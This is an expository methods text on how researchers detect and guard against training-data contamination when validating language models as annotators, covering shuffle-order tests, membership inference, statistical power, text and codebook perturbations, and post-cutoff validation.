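Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, need no unseen texts because they compare a dataset with shuffled copies of itself. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically favour the published order. A model trained on the file may favour it, having learned which item follows which.

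The basic test has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order and record the log-probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the items many times and record the log-probability of each version.
3. Calculate p = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one + 1) / (number of shuffled versions + 1).

If two of 99 shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, p is 3/100 = 0.03. The smallest possible p-value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. A second version of the test avoids this by splitting the dataset into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 items, and shuffling within each. It then uses a t-test to check whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffled order across the blocks.

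To see how well the test works, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test clearly detected every set planted ten or more times, and sometimes one planted only twice. When they ran it on four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to 7-billion-parameter models and flagged several multilingual datasets in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One of these, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If those questions are adjacent in the file, an unexposed model could also assign a higher probability to the published order, because the questions share a topic.

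For the same reason, the test doesn't work on manifesto sentences in their original order, since any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. It is better suited to data such as labelled tweets that the dataset's creators shuffled before publishing. A positive result there would also be stronger evidence that the model has seen the labels than its completing a tweet would be. The tweets may appear elsewhere on the web, but their order exists only in the dataset, usually in the same file as the labels.

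### Pooling weak signals over a dataset

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models, but only when they pool many documents. A difference too small to classify one text may become clear when averaged over thousands of texts.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tests three pooled methods in a large audit. Dataset inference calculates several scores for the suspect texts and for similar texts known to be unseen, learns how to weight the scores, and then tests whether the suspect texts look more like training data. When no unseen texts are available, post-hoc dataset inference has another model write artificial ones. CoDeC places another item from the dataset before each text. The added item usually helps a model predict text from an unfamiliar dataset, so CoDeC's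 contamination score is the share of texts whose probability falls when the item is added.

Across 25 models, the methods gave the correct answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Adding up the published results by method gives:

| Method | Correct | Cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

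An inconclusive result counts as incorrect here, which lowers CoDeC's share.

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same source, but worse on ordinary benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on OLMo 2, using the test part of each benchmark as the unseen comparison. The method correctly flagged the training part of GSM8K, but also flagged the training parts of two benchmarks that OLMo 2 had not been trained on. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15. This is probably because the two parts of a benchmark differ in difficulty or style, which causes the same problem as a difference in date. On medical models, the method missed the training part of the MedQA exam dataset every time.

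One of the other two methods relies on a model that generates artificial texts. When that model had only 2,000 texts to learn from, a classifier could spot its output from the wording alone. When Zarzecki and colleagues used texts from a generator trained on nearly the full corpus, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few validation samples have even 2,000 texts. The other method, CoDeC, gave higher scores to pretraining corpora than to benchmarks used only for evaluation, but it could not tell the training part of a dataset from the test part. It can therefore suggest that a model was trained on similar material, but not that it was trained on these particular items.

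### What a closed service still permits

The tests differ in what the researcher needs to get back from the model:

| Test | Required output |
|---|---|
| Loss, Min-K% | The probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies |
| Min-K%++, a later variant | Probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary at every position |
| Order test | The probability of a long sequence of supplied items |
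| Dataset inference, CoDeC | The probability of every token in many supplied texts |
| Context-shift test | The next token only, but as a continuation of a supplied text |
| Completion and quiz | An ordinary answer |

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, report that the services for leading models reveal little or no probability information. The tests in the first four rows therefore cannot be run on most closed models. These tests need the probabilities the model assigns to the researcher's text, so probabilities for the model's own answers are not enough.

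Lau and colleagues designed the context-shift test for this situation. It applies CoDeC's idea to single predicted tokens:

1. Take a document from the dataset, give the model the true text up to some point, and record whether it predicts the next token correctly.
2. Repeat this with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front.
3. Count a change from wrong to right as "helped" and a change from right to wrong as "hurt".
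4. The contamination score is the number of "hurt" changes divided by all changes.

If the model has not seen a text, adding other documents as context gives it useful vocabulary and phrasing, so most changes to its predictions should be improvements. If it has memorised the text, many of its predictions are already right, and the added context can only make those worse. The score is the share of affected positions where the context hurt. In one example with a small Pythia model, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11 in a patent text from the training data, a score of 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, a score of 0.09.

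Only about a tenth of positions change. To save queries, the method checks at most 16 positions per document, choosing those where the preceding words also appear in the added extracts. An audit of 100 documents therefore takes at most 3,200 queries.

On 11 open base models (models without instruction tuning), the context-shift test separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952. The best rival method that also used only text output reached 0.732. With a threshold set on other models, the context-shift test detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. For single documents, its AUC was 0.780.

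The unseen datasets were mostly newer than the seen ones, so the date problem could also arise here. A classifier using only the text separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets, so that exposure no longer depended on date or subject, and the test's AUC was 0.858. They also tested two datasets that a text classifier could separate perfectly. The score was high for whichever one they had trained the model on, and about equal for the two when they had trained it on both or neither. This is good evidence that the test responds to exposure. But most of the seen datasets in the main experiment were large parts of the training corpus, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and a few hundred coded speeches would leave a much weaker trace.

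The test worked poorly on commercial models. It needs "prefill", which lets the user write the start of the model's reply for it to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefill, but without added context about 93% of their replies were in the voice of an assistant instead of continuing the document. They produced the correct next token at only about 1% of positions, compared with 73% for open models with prefill. The scores mostly reflected when the models switched from replying as an assistant to continuing the text. Opus 4.5 got the maximum score of 1.00 on a maths benchmark because of three changes in a single document. Lau and colleagues do not treat the Claude scores as evidence about contamination.

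DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 did continue the text, but their scores on material they had almost certainly seen were close to those on new material. They scored 0.42, 0.58 and 0.49 respectively on Wikipedia text from the Pile, and 0.48, 0.48 and 0.46 on Reddit posts from 2026. One reason is that strong models predict familiar kinds of text well without context, so adding context changes few of their predictions. The method may therefore become less sensitive as models improve. Some providers have also withdrawn prefill for newer models.

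### How large a leak a test can miss

A test may find no evidence of exposure because the model never saw the data, or because the test was too weak to detect that it had. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) sets out how to tell these cases apart. The distinction depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting exposure when there is some.

Let α be the share of the sample that was in the training data, and m the number of texts tested. Let e be the separability, the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen texts, divided by the standard deviation among unseen texts. Exposure of a share α moves the sample's average score by α·e standard deviations. Chance alone moves it by about 1/√m. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two:

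signal = α · e · √m

For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-positive rate, the signal has to be about 2.486 (1.645 for the false-positive rate plus 0.841 for the power). The smallest detectable share is therefore

α = 2.486 / (e√m)

With e = 0.3 and 500 texts, this is 2.486 / (0.3 × 22.36) = 0.37. The test would miss a leak affecting 20% of the validation sample about 60% of the time. If the model recalled the labels of all the exposed texts, and the agreement rates were 0.98 and 0.72 as in the earlier examples, a 37% leak would raise measured agreement by 0.10.

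| Separability e | 100 texts | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 26% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"None" means the test would be underpowered even if every text had been in the training data. The detectable share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many texts.

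An e of 0.3 is fairly generous. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, it corresponds to an AUC of 0.58, higher than any of the five scores that Duan and colleagues tested achieved on the Pile as a whole. Their AUC of 0.52 for Min-K% corresponds to an e of about 0.07. With an e that small, detecting even complete exposure would take roughly 1,100 texts.

The formula also works for quiz answers if each correct choice counts as 1. In the quiz described in the previous section, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original for 92% of older passages and 82% of newer ones. If it had seen all the older passages and none of the newer ones, e would be 0.10/0.38 = 0.26. A quiz with 100 items could then detect exposure only if it was about 96% or more.

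These figures also assume that the researcher knows exactly how unseen texts score. In practice, the researcher has to estimate this from n negative controls, so m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 500 validation texts and 250 controls, the effective sample is 167, and the smallest detectable share at e = 0.3 rises from 37% to 64%.

Even so, the formula can underestimate how many texts a test needs. Shihab and colleagues trained small models on half of a set of texts and used the formula to calculate how many texts they needed to detect 20% exposure with 80% power. In all nine comparisons that passed their validity checks, the test's power was lower than that, between 1% and 74%. They suspect that the normal approximation behind the formula breaks down in small samples, though they did not isolate the cause. Simulating the actual test on separate data gave better sample sizes, with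 power of 79% to 92% in eight comparisons. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommended sample size.

The samples that failed had only 14 to 72 texts, so their failure doesn't show that the 37% figure for 500 texts is far off. In another experiment, the formula gave required sample sizes between 208 and 371 texts, and each time the test reached 80% power at the next larger size tried, 256 or 512. It seems reasonable to treat 37% as a rough figure that is more likely too low than too high.

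A larger sample doesn't help if exposure leaves no trace that the test can detect. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of 200 question-and-answer items and compared its scores with those of a model trained without them. The scores differed by about 1.0 standard deviation for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for items with the words in a different order. They detected no difference when they trained the model on the answers without the questions. These tests might also miss exposure to a file that contains sentence numbers and manifesto codes but not the sentences.

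### Reporting a negative result

In a methods section, "we found no evidence of contamination" can mean only that one test, with the access available, did not detect a difference between the validation texts and the controls. The texts may still have been in the training data. The result is even weaker evidence about the labels, because most of these tests use only the text. The agreement score may also still be biased, because bias also depends on whether the model recalls labels and on how exposed the target corpus is.

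To make the statement informative, the researcher should report the number of texts and controls, whether a text-only classifier could separate them, and the smallest share that the test could have detected. That share depends on e, which a researcher can't normally measure for a closed model, because doing so requires texts that the model is known to have seen and comparable ones that it is known not to have seen. Shihab and colleagues suggest using a table like the one above to show how the conclusion changes with different values. A report on an invented study might read:

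We compared 500 validation texts with 250 texts published after the model's training ended. A classifier using only the wording could not tell the two groups apart, and the membership test found no significant difference between them. Assuming exposure shifts scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the membership test had an 80% chance of detecting exposure if the model had seen about 64% of the validation texts. It cannot rule out exposure to a smaller share, and it did not test whether the model had seen the labels.

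## Changing the text or the codebook to see what drives the label

A researcher can also change the text or the codebook and check whether the model's label changes as it should. This works with closed models because it requires only their labels. It also tests the annotation task itself, whereas most membership tests only show whether the model was trained on the text.

### Four kinds of change

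The earlier sentence "We will raise child benefit by ten pounds a week for every family on a low income" has the archived code 504. A rewording such as "Every family on a low income will get ten pounds a week more in child benefit" keeps the correct code. A small edit can change it. Replacing "raise" with "cut", for example, moves the sentence to 505 (welfare state limitation). Masking replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders. The fourth kind of change alters the codebook instead of the text, by renaming a category, swapping names between definitions or redefining a category, for example so that 504 no longer covers benefits for children.

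| Change | If the model applies the rules | If the model recalls the archived label |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording that keeps the label | Same code | Same code if the memory survives the rewording, otherwise more errors |
| Edit that changes the label | New code | Archived code if the memory survives the edit |
| Masking | Same code, if the text still contains what the rules require | Same code if the model still recognises the passage, otherwise more errors |
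| Renamed category | The new name | The archived name, or more errors |
| Swapped or redefined categories | The code that the new codebook requires | The archived code |

Rewordings and edits detect different kinds of memory. If recall depends on the exact wording, accuracy drops on reworded texts, but the model codes edited texts as well as it would code new ones. If recall survives small changes, accuracy does not drop on reworded texts, but the model keeps giving the archived code after an edit. The planted experiments produced both patterns. Singh's models kept much of their advantage on reworded tasks, while those of Schaeffer and colleagues lost it.

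Real codebooks often depend on such small differences. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PLOVER, a scheme for coding who did what to whom in the news. The correct code is THREATEN if an activist announces a hunger strike against abuses by security forces, PROTEST if the activist stages the strike, and YIELD if the activist ends it after negotiations. A model that had memorised the published sentence with its label might answer PROTEST all three times, but so might a model that had never seen the sentence and associates hunger strikes with protest.

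### Rewording and translation

*CoreEval* tested models on updated versions of public datasets, including tweets labelled for stance, emotion and irony. A language model rewrote each text to include recent news about the people and organisations in it, while keeping the original label. Scores fell by 5.4% for three closed models from 2024 and by 3.6% for eight open-weight models.

The paper suggests that the closed models may be more contaminated, but it also notes that new facts can change the context on which judgements of emotion and stance depend. Errors in the new labels could matter too. Human reviewers checked 50 of the updated texts and rated 94% to 97% accurate, depending on the dataset. If the remaining 3% to 6% no longer fitted their labels, that could explain much of the drop.

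Translation is a more extreme kind of rewording. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose with exposure to the Arabic translations in all four models, by 3 to 11 points at the highest exposure.

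Two detection methods applied to the English questions mostly missed this. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.33 to 0.44, no better than guessing. The other method shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model reverts to the original order. It gave a strong signal for only one model.

Some of the gain may come from practice at multiple-choice questions, since greater exposure also meant more training. Abbas and colleagues held back no test questions for comparison, so their design does not rule this out. One model started at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had trouble with the format.

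Even so, a researcher shouldn't assume that translating a validation sample makes it new to the model, or that finding no labelled copy in English rules out one in another language. Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. This consistency rose sharply with exposure in three of the four models, but only from 0.24 to 0.31 in Mistral 7B, the model with the largest gain in accuracy. The check is hard to interpret for annotation because a model that applies the codebook well should also give the same code in every language.

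### A worked example with a control set

Suppose a researcher takes 200 sentences with archived codes and writes two new versions of each, a rewording that keeps the correct label and an edit that changes it. In this invented example, the model's accuracy is 0.86 on the originals, 0.83 on the rewordings and 0.58 on the edits. The model makes 84 errors on the edits, returning the archived code in 66 of them and some other wrong code in 18.

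These errors suggest recall but don't establish it, because a model that labels mainly by topic words such as "child benefit" would make the same errors on sentences it had never seen. The researcher therefore needs a control set of comparable sentences that nobody has coded before. They can come from the same period as the archived sentences, because only the labels have to be new. The researcher has them coded, then rewords and edits them in the same way as the archived ones. The table shows two possible outcomes.

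| | Archived sentences | Control set, outcome A | Control set, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on rewordings | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on edits | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Edits given the code from before the edit | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Edits given another wrong code | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In outcome A, the model assigns the old code about as often to sentences whose codes it can't have memorised as to those whose codes it could have, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.58 is no evidence of recall. But with 200 sentences in each set, the 95% interval for the difference in the fourth row runs from about −8 to +10 points, so the model may still recall some codes.

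In outcome B, the difference is 16 points, with an interval from about 8 to 24. That does support a claim about recall. The same formula as for wrong gold labels gives the share of archived codes that the model recalls:

share recalled = (0.33 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.19

The true share could be higher, since some memories may not survive the edit.

Comparing accuracy on the originals alone would have missed this, because 0.86 and 0.83 are within sampling error of each other. Recall raises accuracy on the originals only where the model would otherwise have been wrong, so recalling 19% of the codes adds 0.19 × 0.17 = 0.03. On the edited texts, every recalled code is an error. Label-changing edits are therefore a sensitive test for recall, but they can give a clear positive result even when recall biases the validity estimate very little.

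The main objection to this kind of test is that models fail on altered texts for many reasons besides memory. The control set accounts for those other reasons only if the edits are equally difficult in both sets. It helps if one person edits all the sentences without knowing which set they belong to. Unnatural edits are a particular risk. For example, few parties would promise to cut child benefit for every low-income family, so a model might treat "cut" as a mistake and code the more plausible meaning.

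Human coders also have to relabel every altered sentence without seeing the intended code, because some rewordings change the correct code by accident and some edits meant to change it don't. The researcher can then drop the sentences on which the coders disagree. Two altered versions of 400 sentences make 800 texts, or 1,600 codings with two coders. That effort is worthwhile if the question is whether a published score depended on recall, but a researcher who only wants to know how accurate the model is would do better to code new texts.

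### Masking names and dates

Masking is meant to stop a model from using what it knows about a speaker or about later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested it on transcripts of earnings calls. They replaced company names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders such as "location x", and asked GPT-4o to identify the company and the date. It named the company for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for more than 82% of calls by each of the seven large technology firms in the test. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 92% of the time. GPT-4o even gave the correct company, quarter and year for an excerpt from the furniture maker Ethan Allen in which only general business language remained.

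These are long texts by well-known companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite some evidence that short news headlines are harder to identify, and a single manifesto sentence might be too. But masking may have failed even if the model doesn't identify a text when asked, because another prompt might succeed and the model could still draw on some of what it knows.

Masking can also remove information that the annotator needs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues use the example of the headline "Instagram tests Reels pause feature as TikTok remains in limbo". With the names masked, a reader can't tell whether a dominant platform is taking advantage of a rival's troubles or the headline is about two unknown start-ups. Similarly, masking the party's country would remove information needed to apply code 101. Halterman and Keith found that coders couldn't label some manifesto sentences, even unmasked, without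 seeing the preceding sentence.

A lower score on masked texts therefore has at least three possible causes: the model may have lost access to a memorised label, to the party's reputation or to facts that the codebook allows it to use. Having people code the masked texts helps to identify the third cause, since their agreement with the gold labels should also fall if the texts no longer contain enough information. Swapping one party's name for another's, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers did, measures the effect of reputation more cleanly.

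Lopez-Lira and colleagues propose having a model restate each headline as general economic logic before masking it. This made the headlines harder to identify, particularly their dates, and forecasts based on the resulting text were right 50.6% to 57.9% of the time. The method is less suitable for annotation, because the researcher would code the model's summary instead of the original text, and the model would write that summary from text that still identified its subject.

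### Renamed, swapped and redefined categories

Halterman and Keith designed seven behavioural tests of whether a model follows a codebook. Four need no gold labels. They check whether the model:

- answers only with labels that are in the codebook
- can name a category when given its exact definition
- can label the codebook's own examples
- gives the same answers when the categories are in a different order

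They ran the tests only on BFRS, the dataset on political violence in Pakistan. Three of the four open-weight models did well on the first three tests, but all four were sensitive to the order of the categories.

Halterman and Keith ran the other tests, which use gold labels, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, they added the rule "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" to a category, and a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model passes only if it rejects the category when both the rule and the elephant are present, and ignores either one on its own. Both models did poorly. The models also scored lower when Halterman and Keith replaced the category names with generic ones such as LABEL_1, and when they swapped the names between definitions.

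Removing parts of the BFRS codebook lowered Mistral's F1 in Halterman and Keith's test. F1 was 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the category names, and 0.20 with only the names and definitions, so adding definitions to the names lowered the score.

The models made some use of the codebook. Rewriting it in a consistent format raised Mistral's F1 by 0.09 on BFRS and by 0.14 on the protest data, but only by 0.01 on manifestos. Halterman and Keith read 62 of Mistral's manifesto answers and found that 45% did not follow the instructions on permitted labels and 29% contained mistakes of meaning or reasoning. In one, the model suggested the welfare category for a sentence about education funding, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category.

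A lower score after a swap doesn't show what the model did instead. For example, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that performance dropped significantly when definitions were swapped or corrupted, and concluded that models rely heavily on definitions. But a model that was merely confused by the swap would also score lower.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, therefore sorted the answers. They used the same three datasets as Halterman and Keith and gave every definition a different category's name. If the definition of a march now had the name RALLY, for example, a model following the codebook would answer RALLY for a text about a march, and a model keeping to the original meaning would answer MARCH. These are the results for Mistral 7B, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 texts per dataset:

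| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original name | Another valid name | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

Mistral kept the original name more often than it followed the definition, but on two datasets it mostly did neither. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the definition for about a quarter of the protest and violence texts and for none of the manifesto sentences.

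Mishra and colleagues also put labelled examples in the prompt, choosing those most similar to the text being coded. This raised Mistral's F1 on BFRS from 0.55 to 0.77. Assigning the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on BFRS and manifestos. The examples influenced Mistral far more than the definitions did. After the label names were rearranged, its F1 under the new codebook was about 0.02 if the examples kept their old names, and 0.49 to 0.70 if they used the new ones.

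He and colleagues ran similar tests on PLOVER with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Reversing the order of the codebook changed 21% of the labels, although accuracy barely changed (from 0.619 to 0.625). A researcher who rewords a text and sees some labels change should therefore keep in mind that changes unrelated to the text can have a similar effect. When they swapped the category names, F1 under the new codebook was only 0.08. But the instructions and some of the definitions still used the original names, so the prompt contradicted itself. He and colleagues did not test human coders, who would probably also make mistakes if they had to label every march a "rally".

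Swapped names are an artificial test, and a capable model might reasonably treat them as a mistake. Realistic changes to a definition have a clearer effect. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label toxic comments using definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group such as a race or religion, made the models label too few comments as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad definitions led to too many, by 9 to 13 points.

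Accuracy was 82.0% with the dataset's own definition and between 76.4% and 82.6% with the six others, so a good score is weak evidence that the model applied the intended definition. The models' stated confidence didn't show this either, as it averaged 85% to 91% whichever definition they used.

### Familiar meanings and remembered items

A model that keeps answering PROTEST after a swap may have memorised the label of that text, or it may just be relying on the usual meaning of "protest". Several results suggest that the usual meaning explains much of this behaviour. Halterman and Keith found that models depended on category names in BFRS, the dataset whose labels were least likely to have leaked.

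Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the labelled training part of each dataset, then repeated the swap on texts from a separate part. The models kept the original name more often in all six cases, by 5 to 29 points. Their use of the definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. The models had learned how each dataset used its category names and applied this to other texts, so they didn't need to remember individual items. A closed model whose fine-tuning data included the same training examples would probably behave the same way.

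Casanova and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly. They asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how close its answer was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with closer answers labelled more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 model-dataset pairs). Three measures of how well the models could continue the datasets' texts correlated slightly negatively with accuracy (−0.15 to −0.19). This is evidence that familiarity with a concept helps, but it doesn't rule out recall of the labels, because the continuation measures only test memory of the texts.

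Only memorised labels inflate the validation score, because familiar meanings help the model just as much on the target corpus.

A researcher can separate recall from the familiar meaning of the name by running the swap on both archived and newly coded texts. If the model keeps the original name for 56% of the archived texts and 55% of the new ones, familiar meaning is enough to explain the result. If it keeps the name for only 40% of the new texts, the earlier formula gives a recalled share of (0.56 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.27.

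None of the three teams that swapped category names tested a closed model, so current closed models may follow a rearranged codebook much better than the models tested. Numerical codes can also have familiar meanings, because a model that has learned the public manifesto codebook may associate 504 with its category there. New placeholders, assigned at random and used throughout the prompt, are safer.

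## Validating on material the model has not seen

Tests for recall and exposure help a researcher judge an existing validation score, but validating the model on material it has not seen avoids much of the need for them. The researcher can code old texts afresh, choose texts published after the model's training ended, or use texts and labels that have never been public.

| Validation material | Text contamination | Label contamination | Main drawback |
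|---|---|---|---|
| New labels on old public texts | Possible | Excluded | The model may know the texts and what happened next |
| New labels on texts published after training | Excluded, except for repeated passages | Excluded | Topics and difficulty may have changed |
| Texts and labels that were never public | Excluded, unless someone has uploaded them | Excluded, unless someone has uploaded them | The texts may be unlike the target corpus |

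None of these options excludes codebook contamination, unless the codebook is also new or private.

Adding new labels to old texts is usually the best option, because the texts can come straight from the target corpus. The model may have seen them in training, but this is not a problem if they are sampled at random from that corpus. Private texts, such as answers to open survey questions, give the most protection against contamination, but a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the model would code newspaper articles.

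### GPT-4 on password-protected datasets

Researchers can also use existing labels that only people with a login can download. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, took 27 annotation tasks from 11 datasets used in recent articles in leading journals. They got the datasets from password-protected archives or directly from the articles' authors. Each task was a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a tweet criticises an academic paper.

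They based GPT-4's prompts on the instructions given to the original coders. For each task, they used 250 labelled texts to revise the prompt, then scored GPT-4 on 1,000 others. These are the results across the 27 tasks:

| | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest task | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Median task | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
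| Highest task | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The median F1 was 0.707. Precision or sensitivity was below 0.5 on nine tasks, and both were below 0.5 on three of these. Precision and sensitivity were both above 0.7 on only eight tasks. Sensitivity was higher than precision on 20 tasks, so on those tasks GPT-4 wrongly applied a category more often than it missed one. Even within one dataset of political speeches, F1 ranged from 0.26 on one task to 0.81 on another.

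GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models. The variation between tasks is probably a more lasting result, and it is a good reason to validate each task separately, as Pangakis and Wolken recommend.

Their design mainly guards against label contamination. They accept that GPT-4's training data may have included the tweets and Facebook posts, but are certain that it did not include the labels. They cannot be certain of this, because anyone with access to an archive could have uploaded a copy elsewhere. Still, the labels are much less likely to have been in the training data than those of a popular public benchmark.

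### Why a lower score does not prove contamination elsewhere

Earlier studies, many of them on public benchmarks, reported that language models matched or beat human annotators. Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse on their tasks because it could not have memorised the labels, though they say they can't be certain. Several other explanations are possible.

F1 depends partly on how common the category is. Suppose a model finds 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other texts. If half of all texts belong to the category, F1 is 0.84. If only a tenth do, F1 falls to 0.59, even though the model's error rates are the same.

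The tasks may also be harder or the gold labels worse. GPT-4 did poorly on tasks where the original coders had agreed least, and on tasks that required cultural knowledge, such as distinguishing references to national, racial and religious identity.

In a companion study, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), Pangakis and Wolken tested GPT-4 on 14 tasks, also from password-protected archives, and its median F1 was 0.59. That is 0.12 lower than in the larger study, although neither set of labels was public. The choice of tasks could therefore easily produce a gap of that size between a public benchmark and a private dataset, even without contamination.

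A more informative test would draw new texts from the same source as the benchmark and have similar coders label them with the same codebook. If the model did much worse on these texts, differences between tasks could not explain the drop.

### Newly devised tasks

Researchers can also invent a task. Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, collected 1,910 sentences about fathers from Swedish parliamentary documents published between 1993 and 2021. They devised labels for the father's role in the family (such as "passive" or "active positive caring"), whether the sentence described that role explicitly, and whether it stated a fact or an ideal. Three of the researchers independently coded the same 350 sentences.

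GPT-4 agreed with these coders about as well as they agreed with one another, which was not very well. The coders' average F1 was between 50% and 60%. Lupo and colleagues argue that the model cannot have memorised a new task. That is true of the labels, but they acknowledge that the sentences were public.

A score on a new task can still be too high for reasons other than contamination, such as comparing prompts on the same data used to report the result. Lupo and colleagues compared prompts on the same 350 sentences they used to report agreement, though they recommend a further check on a separate random sample.

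In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) created the texts as well. The benchmark, ContentBench, contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, half written by GPT-5 and half by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five categories include genuine praise and sarcastic critique. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled each post. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, then checked every label by hand.

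Haman tested 59 models on labelling posts in September 2025, and the best low-cost models matched 97% to 99.8% of the reference labels. The models can't have memorised these labels, because Haman produced them in the same month. But the labels are the consensus of three language models, so, as Haman notes, the scores don't show how well a model agrees with trained human coders. The four best models were all from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had written half the posts and helped label all of them, so some of their success may come from being similar to that model.

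The posts and labels are now on a public website. This doesn't affect the 2025 scores, but newer models may have been trained on the benchmark. A researcher could check for this by generating new posts with the same procedure, as long as the three labelling models remain available. If a newer model did clearly better on the published posts than on the new ones, it would probably have memorised some of the labels.

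### What a cutoff date guarantees

To validate a model on texts that postdate its training, researchers need to know when that training ended. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists the cutoffs of eight current models, which range from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Cutoff dates don't all mean the same thing. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5* lists separate dates for reliable knowledge and training data, though both are January 2026. The training-data date is the one that matters for validation. *BioStudyBench* tests GPT-6 Astra on biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, but that model's training data may run to 6 August, over three months past its stated cutoff, so the model may have seen any papers from July or early August.

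Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has seen nothing newer, because the cutoff may cover only pretraining, while developers collect user preferences after that date for later training stages. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and other data that users have agreed to share. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) selects models by their cutoffs, but notes that this doesn't prove that the data from later training stages contain nothing newer.

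Paleka and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had been trained on material from after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it did not know when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past October, but the press had discussed a possible November meeting in October, so the model could have guessed the date.

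In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested cutoffs more systematically. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which answer quality dropped. They also asked some models to state their own cutoffs.

| Model | Stated by developer | Drops in knowledge | Given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2023 |
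| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | – |

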